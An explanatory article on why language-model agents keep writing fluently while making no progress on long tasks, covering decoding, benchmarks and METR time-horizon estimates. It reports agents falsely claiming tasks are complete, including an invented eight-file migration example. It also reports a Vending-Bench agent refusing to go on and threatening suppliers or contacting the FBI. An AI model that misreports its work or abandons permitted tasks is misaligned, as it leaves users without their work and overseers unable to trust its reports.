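# Why language models can write fluently while losing progress on long tasks

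## What does it mean to write fluently and make no progress?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. When connected to the right tools, it can also run code, search the web and operate other software, so people increasingly give these models jobs with many steps, such as repairing a program or handling a customer's complaint from start to finish. On these jobs, a model can keep writing clear, sensible-looking sentences without getting any closer to finishing, and someone reading them may think the work is progressing even though the files or database haven't changed in an hour.

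Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that models now solve in a single pass reasoning problems that would have counted as research a few years ago. But when the same models work for hours, they lose track of an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done.

### How a language model writes

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words ("unfinished" might be one token or two). Given some text, the model computes how likely each token it knows is to come next. *Text Generation*, a set of lecture notes by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), describes the rest as a loop in which the model chooses a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. This is called autoregressive generation. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for every token after it. The model can write a correction later,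 but it doesn't erase earlier tokens.

One way to choose the next token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. Another is to draw at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. Temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, if two candidates have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 2 changes them to roughly 0.67 and 0.33, making the less likely token more likely to be drawn. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.94 and 0.06. As the temperature approaches zero, the draw almost always picks the most probable token, as greedy decoding does.

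The probabilities themselves come from training. In next-token prediction, developers take existing text and adjust the model until it gives high probability to each token of that text, given the tokens before it. The University of Washington's *Natural Language Generation* (2026), a set of course slides, gives the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = −Σₜ log P(y*ₜ | y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁)

Here y*ₜ is the actual token at position *t* in the training text. A token adds 0.69 to the total if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The asterisks mark tokens from the training text. During training, the model predicts each token from the true text so far, even where its own previous guess would have been different. This is called teacher forcing. After training, there is no true text to follow, so the model continues from whatever it has produced.

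Current language models generate text by predicting the next token, but they learned only partly that way, so critics who call them "just next-token predictors" are only partly right. According to *Environments as Scaffold* (2026), developers usually train models to act as agents by fine-tuning them on examples and then applying reinforcement learning. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts a whole task and is rewarded for the result, regardless of the wording that led to it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, to reinforcement learning. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

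The context is all the text available to the model when it produces the next token, including its own past output. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it acts through tools, receives the result and acts again. The software around it is the harness, which supplies the context, runs the tools and determines when to stop the loop. Many harnesses base that decision partly on the model's own report that it has finished.

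### Fluency, coherence and progress

Fluency is how natural and locally coherent a text is, regardless of what it achieves. A fluent text can still be incoherent as a whole, because each sentence can follow smoothly from the last even when the ending is unrelated to the beginning.

Researchers knew this gap well in the days of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Progressive Generation of Long Text with Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports a test in which three university students rated long passages separately for fluency and coherence. All the systems got similar marks for fluency, but over 86% of the sentences from the paper's own system fit what came before, at least ten points more than for any other system. The study was small (fifty passages per system), but it shows that readers gave good marks for fluency even to passages that were much less coherent. *Improving Language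 Generation with Sentence Coherence Objective* (2020) reports that GPT-2 drifted off topic over time, and that a version that stuck to its topic sometimes wrote less natural sentences.

*Language Modeling via Stochastic Processes* (Wang, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) offers a mathematical description of this wandering. It treats each sentence as a point in an abstract space where neighbouring sentences of a text lie close together. In this space, text without a goal moves like Brownian motion, the random jitter of a speck of dust in water. Each point is near the last one, but nothing pulls the path in any particular direction. Text with a goal moves like a Brownian *bridge*, a random path with both ends fixed. If it starts at z₀ and must arrive at z_T, its expected position at time *t* is (1 − t/T)z₀ + (t/T)z_T, which shifts steadily from start to destination. The two kinds of path can look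 much alike over two or three sentences, and the missing destination shows only over the whole length. The description is useful, but there is less support for using it as a remedy, because the paper carries a correction saying that the original code did not use the goal when generating text.

Even perfectly coherent writing is not progress on a task. An essay on how to update eight files can be coherent throughout without updating any of them, and an agent that writes in ungrammatical fragments may finish the whole job. Coherent actions don't guarantee progress either. Chen and colleagues define coherence in actions as staying consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan, and an agent can do that with a plan that doesn't work.

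Task progress is a change in the state of the task that leaves less work to do. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state together with a criterion that someone can check, so progress means getting closer to meeting that criterion. The model's account of its work is at most a clue to whether it has made progress.

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, measured agents' actual progress separately from the progress they reported. The agents served simulated customers and labeled each message with the stage the task had reached. To find the correct label, the researchers replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and checked its state before looking at the model's label. In one run the model succeeded although both of its mid-task reports named the wrong stage, while in other runs it reported completion with work still to do.

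### An invented example: eight files

Suppose a company asks an agent to move a program from an old date-handling library to a new one. Eight files use the old library, and they call one another's functions, so a change in one can break another. A file counts as done when it uses only the new library and its tests pass. The table below is a made-up record of the agent's first ten turns.

| What the agent writes | Files done |
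|---|---|
| 1. "Eight files use the old library. I'll start with the simplest and work up." | 0 |
| 2. "The first two needed only small changes. Both now pass their tests." | 2 |
| 3. "The scheduler was trickier because it compares time zones. I rewrote the comparison, and its tests pass." | 3 |
| 4. "Next is billing. One test fails because the new library rounds times differently, so I'll adjust the rounding." | 3 |
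| 5. "That fixed the test but broke another. I'll restore the file and take a more careful approach." | 3 |
| 6. "Looking at billing afresh, the cause appears to be rounding. I'll adjust it." | 3 |
| 7. "This resolves the first failure but introduces a second. Restoring the file is the safest option." | 3 |
| 8. "Before continuing, it's worth setting out a plan: rounding first, then the other files, then a full test run." | 3 |
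| 9. "With a clear plan in place, I'll now adjust the rounding in billing." | 3 |
| 10. "The migration is complete. All eight files use the new library and all tests pass." | 3 |

The agent comes across as a careful colleague in the left-hand column. Turn 8 may be the best-written turn, but the right-hand column stops at three.

Stagnation is continued activity without task progress. Identifying it takes some care because a flat count for a turn or two is normal in any difficult job. In turn 5, the model learns that the obvious fix breaks another test, which is useful, but it doesn't use that information in turn 6.

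From there the agent is looping, a form of stagnation in which the same text, action or line of reasoning recurs. The wording changes each time, but the edit is the same. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. A small model trained on successful transcripts from a much larger one sent nearly the same web search turn after turn on a research question, although the earlier searches had failed. Cao and colleagues score stagnation by how closely each turn resembles an earlier one. On the invented transcript, such a score would catch turn 7 but could easily miss turn 8, which contains a new plan and no work. It would also count harmless repetition as stagnation, such as running the tests again after every change, so they mainly compare the small model's score with the large one's. Their trained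 models had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results are weak evidence of how often the strongest models loop.

Turn 10 is a false completion, a report that the task is done when it is not. Wang and colleagues recorded another, in which an agent had to restore a customer's mobile data to at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the model called the function that signals completion, and the harness ended the run.

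*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 computer tasks, with three hours for each. When an agent claimed to have finished a task, the test harness checked the claim and could send the agent back to work. Of these completion claims, 92% came in runs that never passed. This figure counts claims rather than runs, so one failed run can count many times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, averaged 24 claims in each task it failed to solve.

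The table gives no credit for a billing file that is nine-tenths finished, and the same benchmark shows how much progress such marking can hide. Li and colleagues graded partial work as well as final success. On 30 tasks where agents had to rebuild a scientific or engineering tool from examples of its behaviour, the average score was 0.22 under all-or-nothing marking and 0.65 with credit for partial work. Among the runs that never succeeded, every model's average was higher after three hours than after one, so an unfinished task is not in itself evidence of stagnation. Averages can also conceal stalled runs. Of 693 runs that Li and colleagues followed past the first half hour, 267 gained more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 after that point. The others gained less or slipped back, some presumably because they had little left to gain.

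### The length of a task

The ten short turns in the example fit easily into the context of any current model, so the agent didn't run out of room, and the record of the failed rounding fix was available to it the whole time.

The guess confuses three properties that Chen and colleagues separate. A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps it needs. Context length is how much text the model can take in at once. Stored memory is information that stays available from one step or session to a later one, for instance in a file of notes. A task with few steps can involve an enormous document, and a small context can be enough for a long task if the harness keeps good notes. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and Koul, 2026) reports an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published research result, with a person checking in once a day. Its context was cleared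 repeatedly, but it could continue the work because the harness maintained summary files of limited size, each condensing more detailed records below it.

Horizon can also mean the working time a task would take a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this human time as a measure of difficulty. It differs from how long the agent runs, since an agent can work all night on a twenty-minute task and still fail. METR also counts a task as long only if its parts are connected. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. By that standard, the eight-file job is longer than its hardest file only because the files depend on one another.

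Models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and the best can complete some that take about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays press coverage of METR's November update. A current model would therefore probably finish all eight files, and would be more likely to stall on a much longer job.

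## What goes wrong when agents and conversations run long?

One way to find out where longer jobs stall is to keep adding steps to a task that an agent can already finish. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, with a set of tests called HORIZON. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, the command line, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. For the websites and the command line, they started only from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run.

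The researchers measured a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site takes eight actions. They lengthened command-line and database tasks by adding steps that no agent could skip, such as a permission check before changing a file. They lengthened website and robot tasks by joining separate tasks into one request, such as finding out what customers thought of a brush and also finding the totals of two past orders.

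As tasks got longer, success rates held steady or slipped a little at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came almost immediately for web agents and later for command-line and database agents. GPT-5-mini succeeded on 93% of the shortest robot-arm tasks, then on 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

The robot results are weaker evidence about long runs than they seem, because the model wrote its whole plan in advance and got no feedback on its early moves. The joined website tasks also wouldn't count as long by METR's standard, because their parts don't depend on one another. The command-line and database tasks are closer to a long job in the usual sense. Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact lengths at which they failed are out of date.

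Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) found a similar pattern in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers on agents. They concluded that failures grow disproportionately as tasks get longer. Agents that did well on the separate parts of a task didn't reliably succeed at the whole.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports a larger test of ten models that anyone can download, with 396 tasks and 23,392 attempts. With a basic harness, average success was 76% on tasks that would take a person up to five minutes and 52% on tasks of two hours or more. The drop depended heavily on the kind of work. With credit for partial work, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Some document tasks are short for an agent even though they take a person 45 minutes or more, because they need only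 four to eight tool calls.

### What the failed runs looked like

Of the 3,132 runs in HORIZON, 1,995 failed. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A page loads slowly, and the agent acts as though it has already reached the next one. |
| Instruction | The user asks for a change to all files except their own, and the agent changes every file. |
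| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished copying the data. |
| False assumption | The agent searches a database for a column that doesn't exist. |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent filters for new products but later puts a refurbished one in the basket, although the rule is still in its context. |
| Memory limitation | The agent needs figures that it read earlier, but they no longer fit in its context. |
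| History error accumulation | A command fails, and the agent carries on with other commands that depend on it. |

Planning errors were the most common type for both models, accounting for 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Memory limitation came second for GPT-5-mini, at 18%, but accounted for only 2% of Claude's failures. Claude's second most common error was failing to detect what had happened in its environment, at 33%.

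The paper's conclusion also lists catastrophic forgetting as a dominant problem, but its counts don't support this. Forgetting and false assumptions together make up less than 3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and less than 5% of Claude's. History error accumulation barely appears, but early mistakes may still do harm because the failure types overlap. A run that starts with a bad plan and builds on it could be counted as either a planning error or history error accumulation.

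The labels are also uncertain. Another language model assigned them, and the researchers compared its labels with a person's on only 40 failed runs. Agreement was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61, so the boundaries between the types aren't obvious even to people who know them.

A trace in the paper shows how an agent can stall after finding the answer. The agent has to report the total of a cancelled order and visit the video games section of a shop. It finds the order and correctly reads the total, $365.42. It then writes that it will report the total after going to the video games page, and keeps moving between pages until it reaches the 60-step limit.

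### A vending machine and a late delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a job in which every step was easy. The agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It found suppliers, ordered goods by email, set prices and collected the cash. A second agent did the physical work, such as moving goods from storage into the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The harness showed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but the model could save notes and look them up later.

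The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the job worked for five hours and finished with $844. But Claude's worst result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that went badly wrong.

These runs usually failed in the same way. After an order, the supplier emailed an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to put them in the machine. The delivery often came later in the day, so the second agent found nothing in storage and reported an error. The agent could have solved this by checking again a few hours later.

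In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that it was closing the business. The simulation kept charging the $2 fee, and the agent reported it to the FBI as a financial cybercrime. By message 391 of 1,076, it was refusing to continue, saying the business was dead. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, threatened a supplier daily with legal action over goods that had in fact arrived, and shortened the notice it gave from 30 days to one second.

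The worst run of OpenAI's o3-mini is probably the clearest example of fluent writing without progress. After the same mistake about a delivery, the model began to describe its tool calls instead of making them. It wrote that it was now advancing the simulation to the next day, which was a sensible next step, but the day didn't change because it hadn't used the tool. When the harness prompted it to continue, it wrote nearly the same sentence again. It went about 1,300 messages without a working tool call.

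Some runs did recover. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and filled hundreds of messages with complaints and stories about itself. It then reread an old email and identified that the goods had arrived after it had tried to stock them. It restocked the machine and made some sales.

The 30,000-token memory limit does not seem to explain why the agents stopped selling, although an agent with a full memory can no longer see its earlier work. Backlund and Petersson compared when each model's memory filled up with when it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse than agents with a smaller one.

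This is good evidence that a full memory wasn't the whole explanation, but nine averages of five runs each are too few to rule out that memory played a part. An agent could also lose something important when its memory fills but do worse as a result only weeks later.

Later models have done much better than the ones in this study. On Vending-Bench 2, a harder version from November 2025 in which a run lasts a simulated year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500 on average.

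### Disorder and repetition

Khanal and colleagues use the word *meltdown* for the point where an agent's behaviour stops making sense, and they built an automatic detector for it. The detector looks at the agent's last five tool calls and calculates their entropy, a measure of how mixed they are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of the five calls that went to a particular tool, and the sum runs over all the tools. If the agent used one tool five times, H is 0. If it used five different tools, H is 2.32. The detector reports a meltdown when H is above 1.711 and higher than it was five calls earlier. H can exceed 1.711 only if the agent used at least four different tools in the five calls, because three tools give at most 1.52.

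On the longest tasks, the detector flagged a meltdown in 19% of DeepSeek V3's attempts and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. The rate was 0% for seven of the ten models. Yet those two models also had the two best average scores on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models try more ambitious plans, which sometimes fail.

The detector may also flag ordinary work as disorder. An agent working normally might use four different tools in four calls to list the files in a folder, read one, edit it and run the tests.

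The detector also can't find loops, because an agent that alternates between two tools forever never scores above 0.97. The harness had a separate rule that ended a run if the agent made exactly the same call three times within six steps. So the 19% is a rough measure of scattered activity and leaves out agents stuck in loops.

Google described the opposite problem in its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5. An outside developer had set up Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Blue*. When its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, although the model could take in a million tokens. The agent did eventually finish the game. This was an observation about one agent, without a controlled comparison, so it can't show whether the length of the context was responsible. (Models also repeat text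 inside a single chain of reasoning, before they take any action at all.)

### Code that gets worse with each change

Sometimes an agent makes progress in a way that makes the rest of the job harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on writing 36 programs and then extending them as the requirements change, through 196 stages in all. One of the programs searches source code. It only has to handle Python in the first stage, but later stages add five other languages and more complicated kinds of search. An agent that designs the whole program around Python has to redo much of it later.

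The agents never saw the tests or the requirements of later stages. They started each stage with an empty context and only their own files from the stage before, so they could be confused by their old code but not by a long transcript.

None of the 15 models got through any problem without failing a test. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. Each stage repeats the tests from earlier stages, so one early bug can make every later stage fail. If only the new tests count, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages. Newer models score about the same on the stricter measure. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, a page of results for the benchmark, lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 14.3%.

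The researchers also measured the quality of the code. They started from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate routes through a function and goes up with every added condition or loop. They gave each function a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

They then calculated what they call *erosion*, the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with a complexity above 10. A program with high erosion has most of its logic in a few complicated functions, which makes it hard to change safely.

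Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agent added almost identical code for each of seven options instead of writing it once and reusing it.

As the programs grew, the agents also passed fewer tests. They passed all the core tests, which cover the explicitly stated requirements, in 64.6% of stages at the start of a problem but only 35.5% at the end. The average cost of a stage more than doubled. Worse code may explain some of this, but the later stages may also have been harder.

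For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects from public repositories. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects, against 0.68 in the agents' code, and rose over time in 53% of them. It grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. This difference in growth rate is less certain than the difference in averages, because each agent step was a whole new feature, while a step in a public project was a saved change of any size.

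Asking for cleaner code helped only partly. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, the average erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code started out cleaner but still got worse with each stage.

### Conversations that lose their way

Models can also lose their way in an ordinary conversation without any tools. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. It took instructions that models could usually follow when given them all at once, and had a simulated user reveal them in pieces, at most one per turn. On average, the models scored 39% lower this way than with the full instruction at the start.

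When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem.

Laban and colleagues repeated each conversation several times to see how much the results varied. A model's better attempts were only about 15% worse than before, but the gap between its better and worse attempts more than doubled. So the models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. They tended to answer in full before they had all the details, then build on that answer when new details arrived. A real user might have pointed out the mistake sooner, whereas the simulated user only supplied the next detail.

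A conversation between two models can also go wrong. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 15 for four discs and 255 for eight.

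In an earlier study by Apple, models failed once the puzzle had about eight discs. Critics said that the models could solve the puzzle but ran out of room to write down all the moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues therefore asked for only a few moves at a time, first from one model and then from two copies taking turns. They ran ten trials for each number of discs from three to ten.

The single model still failed at around eight discs, so lack of room wasn't the whole problem. The pair did worse and began to struggle at four discs. In most trials the two agents broke no rules, but they moved discs back and forth endlessly without getting closer to a solution. They kept using large numbers of tokens, so a person watching would have seen them steadily exchanging moves.

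This was a small experiment with one model, and the paper doesn't report how many trials ended in a loop. In the same paper, the model that failed on a 255-move puzzle reliably solved versions of a river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs of people and up to 200 moves, so the number of moves alone doesn't determine where a model gets stuck.

### Loops that the harness allows

Two agents that move discs back and forth will continue until the software around them stops them, and some of this software has no rule for doing so. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for places where a program could call a model or a tool repeatedly with no firm limit on turns, time or cost. Their software flagged 74 possible cases, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

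The most common kind, with 17 cases, was a program that retries after an error without counting its attempts. One project asks a model for a plan and checks whether the reply has the right format. If it doesn't, the program ignores the error and keeps asking until a reply passes. In another case, an assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again. Each retry makes the conversation longer and adds to the cost.

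Hou and colleagues examined code without running the agents, so they identified loops that could run forever but didn't observe any doing so. The 47 projects are less than 1% of those they searched, but the true number is higher because their software missed at least seven loops that other methods found. They also left out agents that keep working without making progress, because that failure isn't visible in the code.

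A missing limit and a model that makes no progress are separate faults, and a run can have either or both. In HORIZON, Wang and colleagues stopped web agents after 60 steps, and Backlund and Petersson stopped o3-mini after 2,000 messages. Even with these limits, the agents spent much of their time repeating themselves. The limits saved money, but the web agent still hadn't reported the order total, and o3-mini's vending machine still wasn't selling anything.

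## How long a task can models finish, and do small errors explain the limit?

Success rates in HORIZON dropped sharply once the tasks got long enough. Simple arithmetic predicts a decline for any worker that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the job. Its chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and its chance of completing a task of *t* steps is:

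P(success) = pᵗ

To find the longest task the agent can complete at a given success rate *s*, set pᵗ equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives the horizon *H*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Chance of getting one step right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right sounds reliable, but it would fail slightly more than half of all 70-step tasks.

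The same table also gives a reason for optimism, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so the length of task that models can finish could keep doubling while their scores on short tests barely move.

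### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against autoregressive models in talks in 2023. He supposed that each token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. He concluded that the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

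If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,300 tokens (roughly a thousand English words) would be correct only 27% of the time. But the formula doesn't determine how large *e* is. Most tokens can't ruin an answer. Writing "large" instead of "big" does no harm, though one wrong digit might. To have an even chance of getting through 50,000 tokens, a model would need an *e* of about one in 72,000, which is demanding but consistent with the formula.

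The argument also assumes that the chance of an error is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions before using the formula.

If the first assumption is wrong, the formula can overestimate or underestimate how often a model finishes a task. In their own experiments, Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate rose as a task went on, so a formula based on the early steps would be too optimistic. But if errors cluster in certain runs, the formula is too pessimistic. For example, an agent that makes errors on 1% of its steps completes 37% of 100-step tasks if the errors are independent. If half of its runs are free of errors and the other half have an error rate of 2%, the average is still 1%, but the agent completes 57% of the tasks.

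### What repair does

The second assumption matters more, because an agent that can run tests doesn't have to get everything right the first time. Suppose 1% of its steps go wrong, but it catches and fixes 90% of those mistakes before they do any damage. If *r* is the share of errors it repairs, the rate of lasting errors is:

e × (1 − r) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and any unrepaired error ruins the task, its 50% horizon, the task length it can finish half the time, is about 69 steps. If it repaired 90% of its errors, the horizon would rise to about 693 steps, even though it would make errors just as often. If it repaired 99%, the horizon would be about 6,900 steps.

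These figures leave out the extra steps that repair takes and the chance that the agent will "fix" something that was right. If the agent that repairs 90% of its errors also spoils 0.5% of its correct steps, its horizon falls from 693 steps to about 116. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Noticing a mistake isn't enough if the agent then tries the same fix again, as in the invented example of the eight files.

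A model also needs a way to detect its errors. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. A failing test gives an agent that information, but an essay or a business plan may have no equivalent.

There is some evidence that correcting mistakes has helped models finish longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) attributes the growth in task length mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

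### How METR measures a time horizon

Real tasks aren't divided into equal steps, so Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, measured their length in human working time. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as quickly as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions as the agents.

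METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which for two times is the square root of their product. Times of one hour and four hours give two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half, so one very slow person affects the result less. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks in the set METR introduced in January 2026. Typically, about four people had attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead.

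METR then runs each agent six times on each task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check runs in which the agent may have cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve for each agent:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

Here *P* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero when *P* is 50%. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

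The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve passes through 50%. At 80%, the odds of success are four to one, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.7, for example, the factor is about four, and an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours. Which horizon matters depends on how serious a failure would be.

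METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

### The estimates so far

Estimated 50% horizons have grown from minutes to days in under four years. The figures for the two Claude models below come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon | Source |
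|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | 2025 | about 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

The last figure is the least precise. It comes from press coverage of METR's November update, which added much longer tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures. The update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

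Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, or doubled about every three and a half months. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the latest data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether the pace had changed by checking which trend lines best predicted results they hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's horizon, and linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

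Horizons have grown faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, and she gave a one-in-five chance of a horizon longer than about 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result is near the top of her range.

### How far to trust the numbers

The exact horizons are much less certain than their growth. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In September, METR still warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its task set had too few tasks of that length. When METR released the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26 (METR, 2026).

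Horizon estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times in more detail. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could make the doubling time wrong.

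Equal proportional increases in the horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. On this curve, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. So raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

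### Does every minute carry the same risk?

METR's curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

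P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

This is the formula pᵗ again, with t counted in human minutes instead of steps. If the formula is right, we can calculate every other horizon from a single measured one. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a horizon of about 13 hours at 80% success, six hours at 90% and 35 minutes at 99%.

Ord found that this pattern fitted METR's early results fairly well. He also noted that people's success rates on the same tasks fell more slowly than they would under a constant risk, perhaps because people are better at correcting their mistakes.

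METR's results for GPT-5 count against the simplest version of the idea, in which all tasks of the same length are equally likely to fail. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had been an independent coin flip, six attempts would all succeed on only about one task in 64, and all fail on another one in 64. So most of the variation in success was between tasks, not between attempts at the same task.

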